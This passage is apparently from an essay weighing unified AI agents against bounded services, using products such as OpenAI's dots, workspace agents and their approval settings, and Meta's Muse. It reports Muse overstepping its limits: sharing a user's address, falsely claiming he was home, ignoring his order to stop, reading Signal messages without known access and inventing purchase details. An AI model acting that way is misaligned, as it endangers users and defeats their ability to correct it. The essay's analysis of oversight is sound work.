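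OpenClaw is the main evidence against this. Its users installed it themselves, without a large company advertising it to them, and accepted considerable trouble and risk to have an assistant that wakes every half hour. So at least some people want initiative enough to seek it out. They were mostly enthusiasts, who may have enjoyed setting up the agent as much as having its help, but new products often start with such people and spread.

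If the reading is right, Gwern's original claim holds up better than its extension to initiative. Agents could replace tools because customers like what agents do, while the amount of unrequested work depends on what it earns the seller. Many customers might never notice if a company halved its agents' background research to save computing, though they would certainly notice if the agents stopped booking trains.

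Better data could change this picture, and companies could collect most of it easily.

| What a company could measure | If customers want initiative | If the company is pushing it |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice at set-up, with neither option preselected** | Most people turn it on | Few do |
| **A separate price that covers the cost of unrequested work** | Many people pay it | Few do |
| **Use after advertising and reminders are cut back** | It holds up | It drops sharply |
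| **Returns of purchases the assistant suggested** | About as common as for requested purchases | Much more common |
| **Suggestions opened after six months** | About as many as in the first month | Far fewer |

The choice at set-up matters because people tend to leave settings alone. Suppose Meta turned unrequested suggestions on for half its new users and off for the other half, with everyone free to change the setting. After six months, suggestions might be on for 85% of the first group but only 20% of the second. About 65% of people would then be keeping whichever setting Meta had chosen for them. Meta could truthfully announce that 85% of users with suggestions had kept them, but that figure would be very weak evidence of demand.

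People who keep the suggestions on may still ignore them, which is why the last row of the table is useful. An easy test of whether the buyer wants her overnight briefings would be to stop them for two weeks without warning and see whether she writes to ask where they went.

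## Whether the limits on these products last

A company can change most of the limits on its assistant with a software update, so a dot that asks before it emails a supplier this year may not ask next year. The separation between services and the requirement that people approve major decisions are the two limits that matter most to the dispute between those who expect a unified agent and those who side with Drexler. OpenAI has sold agents since early 2025, long enough to see how some of its limits have changed.

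### Two agents become one

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI combined its agent for using websites, Operator, and its agent for writing reports, deep research, into ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains that Operator couldn't analyse a subject in depth, while deep research couldn't operate a website or read pages that required a login. People also gave Operator many requests that suited deep research better.

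A program that sent each request to the right agent would have fixed the bad choices without merging the agents. It would have helped less with jobs that go back and forth between reading and acting. Suppose the buyer wants a second supplier of cardboard boxes. Her assistant finds six firms, logs in to see their trade prices, discovers that two have a minimum order she can't meet, and goes back to searching. Separate agents would need a way to pass along everything learned so far at each switch. OpenAI instead gave one model two kinds of web browser, a command line and direct connections to other programs. These all ran on a virtual computer that kept the task's context as the model moved between them.

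The combined agent did better than the old ones at their own specialities. It scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, 17.4 percentage points more than deep research. On WebArena, which tests tasks on websites, it beat the model behind Operator. The combined agent also ran on a different model, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from merging. Still, the scores are roughly what Shah and Ngo would have predicted, since they doubted that separate services could stay competitive.

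The merger was incomplete. OpenAI planned to close Operator's site within weeks, but it left deep research in the menu for people who preferred its slower, more detailed reports. ChatGPT agent kept the bounded goals of the agents it replaced. It took a task from the user, worked on it and stopped, and repeated a task only if the user scheduled it. The merger therefore supports the view that companies will consolidate their services, but it isn't evidence that goals become open-ended when companies consolidate.

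### One job at a time

A year later, OpenAI launched Presence, which has the opposite design. The product, announced on 22 July (OpenAI, 2026), supplies companies with agents that talk to customers and staff by voice or chat. Each deployment starts with one job, such as billing problems or insurance claims, and the agent gets only the information and access that the job needs. The buyer decides what the agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reviews the conversations and proposes changes, which the buyer's staff can test before approving them.

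This is very close to what Drexler described in 2019, including the extra service that improves the others under human review. It favours his position, because a company that already sells general agents has found a reason to sell narrow ones as well. It is weaker evidence that customers prefer narrow agents, because among the outside companies OpenAI describes, the bank BBVA is still exploring the product and SoftBank is testing it.

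Limiting an agent to a narrow job doesn't guarantee that people keep a part in that job. OpenAI uses Presence for its own English-language phone support, and the agent resolves 75% of incoming issues without a person. Revisions made with Codex cut the share of conversations passed to people by 15 percentage points in ten days. Gwern and Drexler would both have expected this, since phone support is largely a series of quick, repetitive decisions.

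Differences between customers may explain why one company merges its agents for individuals and separates them for businesses. Businesses have already divided their work into jobs, employ people who can write the rules, and have to answer for what an agent tells a customer. Someone at home has no such rules and would probably rather not set up nine agents. If this explanation is right, competition doesn't push every product towards a single agent, because some customers find it worthwhile to divide the work among several.

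A deployment starts with one job, but OpenAI tells companies that they can expand to new uses without starting over. An agent that began with billing, then took on claims, refunds and sales calls, and kept every permission it was given along the way, would no longer be narrow.

A firm may also divide its work among several dots, which people will soon be able to do according to *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026). The buyer's firm could give one dot its invoices and another its suppliers. The invoice dot might recommend paying in 30 days to protect the firm's cash, while the supplier dot recommends paying at once to earn a discount. If the disagreement reaches the buyer, the firm has two services and a person who decides between them. If a third dot settles it, that dot is weighing one part of the business against another, and having three dots instead of one makes little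 difference.

### One interface over many parts

There is a good case for calling a single dot a unified agent already, and also for calling it a set of services that share one interface.

The case for a unified agent is that the buyer deals with one dot, which has one memory, holds her goals and chooses which parts to use. She can't have another company's model do the overnight reading and keep the rest of the dot. Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026) adds that a dot forms memories from what it reads in her apps, even when she hasn't asked about them. An email about the firm's cash problems could therefore affect how the dot plans her holiday. A system needs this kind of shared memory to make trade-offs between areas of her life.

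The case for services is that OpenAI can replace almost any part. For example, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, reports a plan to move dots from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Terra. If the buyer's goals and memories survive the change, they must be stored as records outside the model. A model can then read these records, do a piece of work and finish, without carrying any aim of its own to the next piece. OpenAI has built some of its other products similarly. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe an update in which GPT-6 Pro divides a task among several agents working in parallel, and the user can open each completed part to see what the agent did.

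This second case shows that a dot consists of services, but the whole could still have a long-term goal. McCluskey's pizza company could replace every cook and still spend twenty years trying to dominate the market. The source of the coordinator's goals matters more, and a dot's goals come mostly from its user, either stated or inferred. A dot is closer to a unified agent than ChatGPT agent was, because it covers more of a person's life and keeps its goals for longer. But by 2023 Drexler had come to expect that services dealing directly with people would look like general agents from outside, so a dot's resemblance to one fits both positions.

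### From "Always ask" to "Never ask"

OpenAI's workspace agents, which employees build for repeatable tasks and share with colleagues, provide the clearest example of an approval step that customers can remove. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the default setting for write actions, which change something in a connected app, is "Always ask". Depending on the app, the builder can change this to "Never ask" or choose a custom setting for particular actions. OpenAI advises care with agents that can send, edit, post or delete.

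These agents can also run on a schedule or when another program calls them, which gives builders a reason to loosen the approval setting. Suppose the buyer's firm has an agent that updates delivery dates at three in the morning. Nobody is awake to approve the changes, so either the agent waits until nine or the builder chooses "Never ask". The human step that Gwern describes as slow would take six hours here because the agent starts work on its own while people are asleep, not because people work slowly. A company that adds more unrequested work to its product may therefore weaken its approval requirements without deciding that people should have less control.

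A builder who chooses "Never ask" can make up for some of the lost approval with what OpenAI calls action constraints. The builder describes a limit in ordinary words, the system drafts a rule, and the builder reviews it. A rule might let the agent send email only to addresses inside the firm. The agent could still send a foolish message to a colleague, but it couldn't write to a supplier. The rules limit what the agent may request from an app, but not what the app returns. If a builder forbids searches for the word "confidential", the agent might still receive a confidential email through another search.

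A company can stop requiring users to approve a product's actions and also set firmer limits on what the product can do. That outcome would support Gwern's claim that people tend to be taken out of the loop and Drexler's claim that services can stay bounded.

OpenAI makes its loosest settings harder to reach. According to OpenAI, people can use ChatGPT's app permissions to let it read, take low-risk actions, or do everything without asking. The standard menu for a whole account leaves out the last option, which may be available only for an individual app or connected account. In ChatGPT's desktop program, asking for approval is always available, but two looser modes stay out of the menu until the user turns them on in the settings, according to *权限*, OpenAI's Chinese page on its permission modes.

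One of those modes, called auto-review, approves actions on the user's behalf. An automatic reviewer isn't the user, however good its judgement. If companies replace people with automatic reviewers, they can truthfully say that every action is still checked, even though no person has to approve it.

The rules for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 provide a starting point for measuring how far OpenAI has moved.

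| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI's products, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading connected accounts** | During a task | Dots also read when they have no task |
| **Sending an email** | The user has to supervise | A workspace agent may send without asking, if the app and builder allow it |
| **Making a purchase** | Asks first | Dots still ask first |
| **Transferring money from a bank** | The model refuses | Financial transactions may need extra review, and ChatGPT may refuse them |

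OpenAI said in 2025 that it would keep adjusting how much oversight it required. Since then it has loosened its limits on reading and, for businesses, on email, but it has loosened those on money much less. These are different products for different customers, so the table is only a rough guide. Limits on initiative have loosened too. On 28 October 2026, about a month after the launch, dots began texting some American users unrequested updates.

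The table fits Drexler's expectation that gates would disappear for routine actions and remain for major ones. It also fits Horvitz's proposed decision rule, which keeps a gate wherever mistakes would be serious and the assistant isn't accurate enough. Under Horvitz's rule, the gate on purchases would disappear once the assistant became accurate enough. None of these settings involves the strategic decisions that would distinguish the two positions.

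### What experienced users stop approving

How people use settings is more informative than the settings themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic published the largest study of this, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. It analysed millions of interactions, some from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and some from other companies' programs that use Anthropic's Claude models.

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless she changes the setting. Blockchain News reports the study's main figures. According to jc-aiwiki, a collection of research notes, the study defines a new user as someone with fewer than 50 sessions.

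| | New users | Experienced users (about 750 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sessions with full automatic approval** | About 20% | Over 40% |
| **Turns the user interrupts** | About 5% | About 9% |

These users changed the default themselves, so the 40% is fairly good evidence of demand for autonomy. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's reprint of the study, similarly suggests that part of the change may be users adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it.

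The interruptions suggest that these users are still paying attention. If a session had 20 turns and each was equally likely to be interrupted, a new user would step in at least once in 64% of sessions and an experienced one in 85%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something looks wrong.

The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% may partly reflect a change in how users check Claude, with the total amount of checking unchanged or even lower. Users who approve each action can stop Claude by refusing, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they turn approval off, they can stop it only by interrupting. The figures also compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who trusted Claude least may have quit long before their 750th session.

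Anthropic also measured how long Claude worked before stopping. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that people were giving Claude less freedom than it could handle. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic calls this "deployment overhang" and cites as evidence METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

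METR's five-hour estimate is for tasks the model completes half the time. People should check the work of a model that fails that often, so some of the overhang may be sensible caution. The study also notes that the five hours are how long a person would need for the task, not how long the model runs.

Most of this activity was in software, as the Decoder's title suggests. Programmers can run tests and undo changes, so Gwern and Drexler would both expect them to switch to automatic approval early. A similar doubling in the share of automatic approval for supplier contracts would favour Gwern's view. The study's figures are also almost a year old, and the models have improved a lot since then.

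### When an agent goes further than its user meant

Matt Robb, the keyboard seller in Toronto, had let Muse answer messages and, according to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, had given it his address as the pickup location. Muse accepted a lower price and gave a buyer the address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Robb wasn't there and knew nothing about the visit.

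It isn't obvious which of these actions exceeded Robb's instructions. Sood (2026), writing in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* while Meta was still investigating, noted that Muse might have acted on authority it already had. Selling a keyboard involves agreeing a price and telling the buyer where to collect it, but Robb complained that he hadn't authorised Muse to decide when to do either. Muse also made up the claim about being at home.

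Robb says he then told Muse to stop sharing his address, but it gave the address out again when he tested it with friends. If his account is accurate, he tried to restore a limit and couldn't, which is more worrying than the first disclosure. Drexler's position requires that people be able to restore review after an error, as well as remove it. A separate check that blocked any message containing the address would have been more dependable than an instruction to Muse.

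The incident did Muse no visible commercial harm. Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong, and downloads continued to climb. A single incident involving one man's keyboard would hardly affect downloads of a heavily advertised app, so their continued growth is weak evidence that customers don't mind. It does suggest that a company can't rely on a drop in sales to learn when an agent has too much freedom.

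Meta did tighten one limit that October. It suspended a feature for sharing Muse conversations after researchers accessed 6,800 of them, including internal company documents (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*). The suspension restricted who could see people's chats but not what Muse could do for its users.

Meta staff reported more cases. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters report based on internal posts, describes Muse reading encrypted messages, making up information about purchases and sending people chats apparently meant for others. *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* (Сизов, 2026) gives some of the details. One employee got a message about the weather and tides that also listed two bank balances. Another got a reminder to answer her sister on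 Signal, an encrypted messaging app, though she was sure she had never given Muse access to it.

The Signal reminder would have been helpful if she had wanted Muse to read her messages. She learned it had access only because it offered help. An assistant that waited for questions might have read the same messages for months without her knowing. Muse changed nothing outside the system, so by the usual test this was harmless read-only work, but she called it a serious breach of privacy. Restricting an assistant to read-only work does little for someone who objects to it having access to their information.

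*‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta called the mishaps isolated incidents and said its employees test different versions of Muse from the ones customers use. Customers may therefore not have the same problems. Meta launched Muse in the European Union on 7 December, less than three weeks after the Reuters report. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) describes separate decisions about what Muse may read, whether Meta may use the conversations to improve its models, and whether to approve an email or purchase.

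Meta therefore offered the product to many more people while keeping the approval gate. The expansion fits the market-pressure argument and the gate fits Drexler's, but three months is too short to give either argument much support.

### Late arrivals in Europe

Gwern acknowledged that law could keep limits in place even if customers and companies both wanted to drop them. Europe is a natural place to look for this effect, because companies have repeatedly released agents there later than elsewhere.

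| | Launch outside the EU | Arrival for EU consumers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Several more countries by 21 February 2025 | 13 March 2025 | At least 20 days |
| **Dots** | 29 September 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 64 days |
| **Muse** | 8 September 2026 | 7 December 2026 | 90 days |

The dates for Operator come from The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025). ChatGPT agent was also unavailable in the European Economic Area and Switzerland at launch, and OpenAI said only that it was still working on access there.

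OpenAI's release notes gave no reason for withholding dots in Europe, so the delay isn't good evidence that European regulation shaped the product. The exclusion covered only the Pro plan for individuals and lasted only about nine weeks. Le Recul points out that companies in Europe could use dots from the start if they paid for Business Premium, so the law can't have kept dots out of Europe altogether. Rules on consumers or personal data might explain the difference between the plans, but so might a decision to begin with fewer users.

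Schock (2026), in *OpenAI Dots*, reports that after the launch, purchases through ChatGPT Wallet were still available only in the United States. Faisal lists Tesco and John Lewis among OpenAI's British partners and describes a dot that builds a basket for Christmas dinner. A shopper in Leeds can have her dot choose the turkey but not pay for it through Wallet. If a legal rule is the reason, the decision to pay may stay with her for years. If OpenAI simply hasn't finished its arrangements with British banks, that decision may pass to the dot by next Christmas, whether or not she wants it to.
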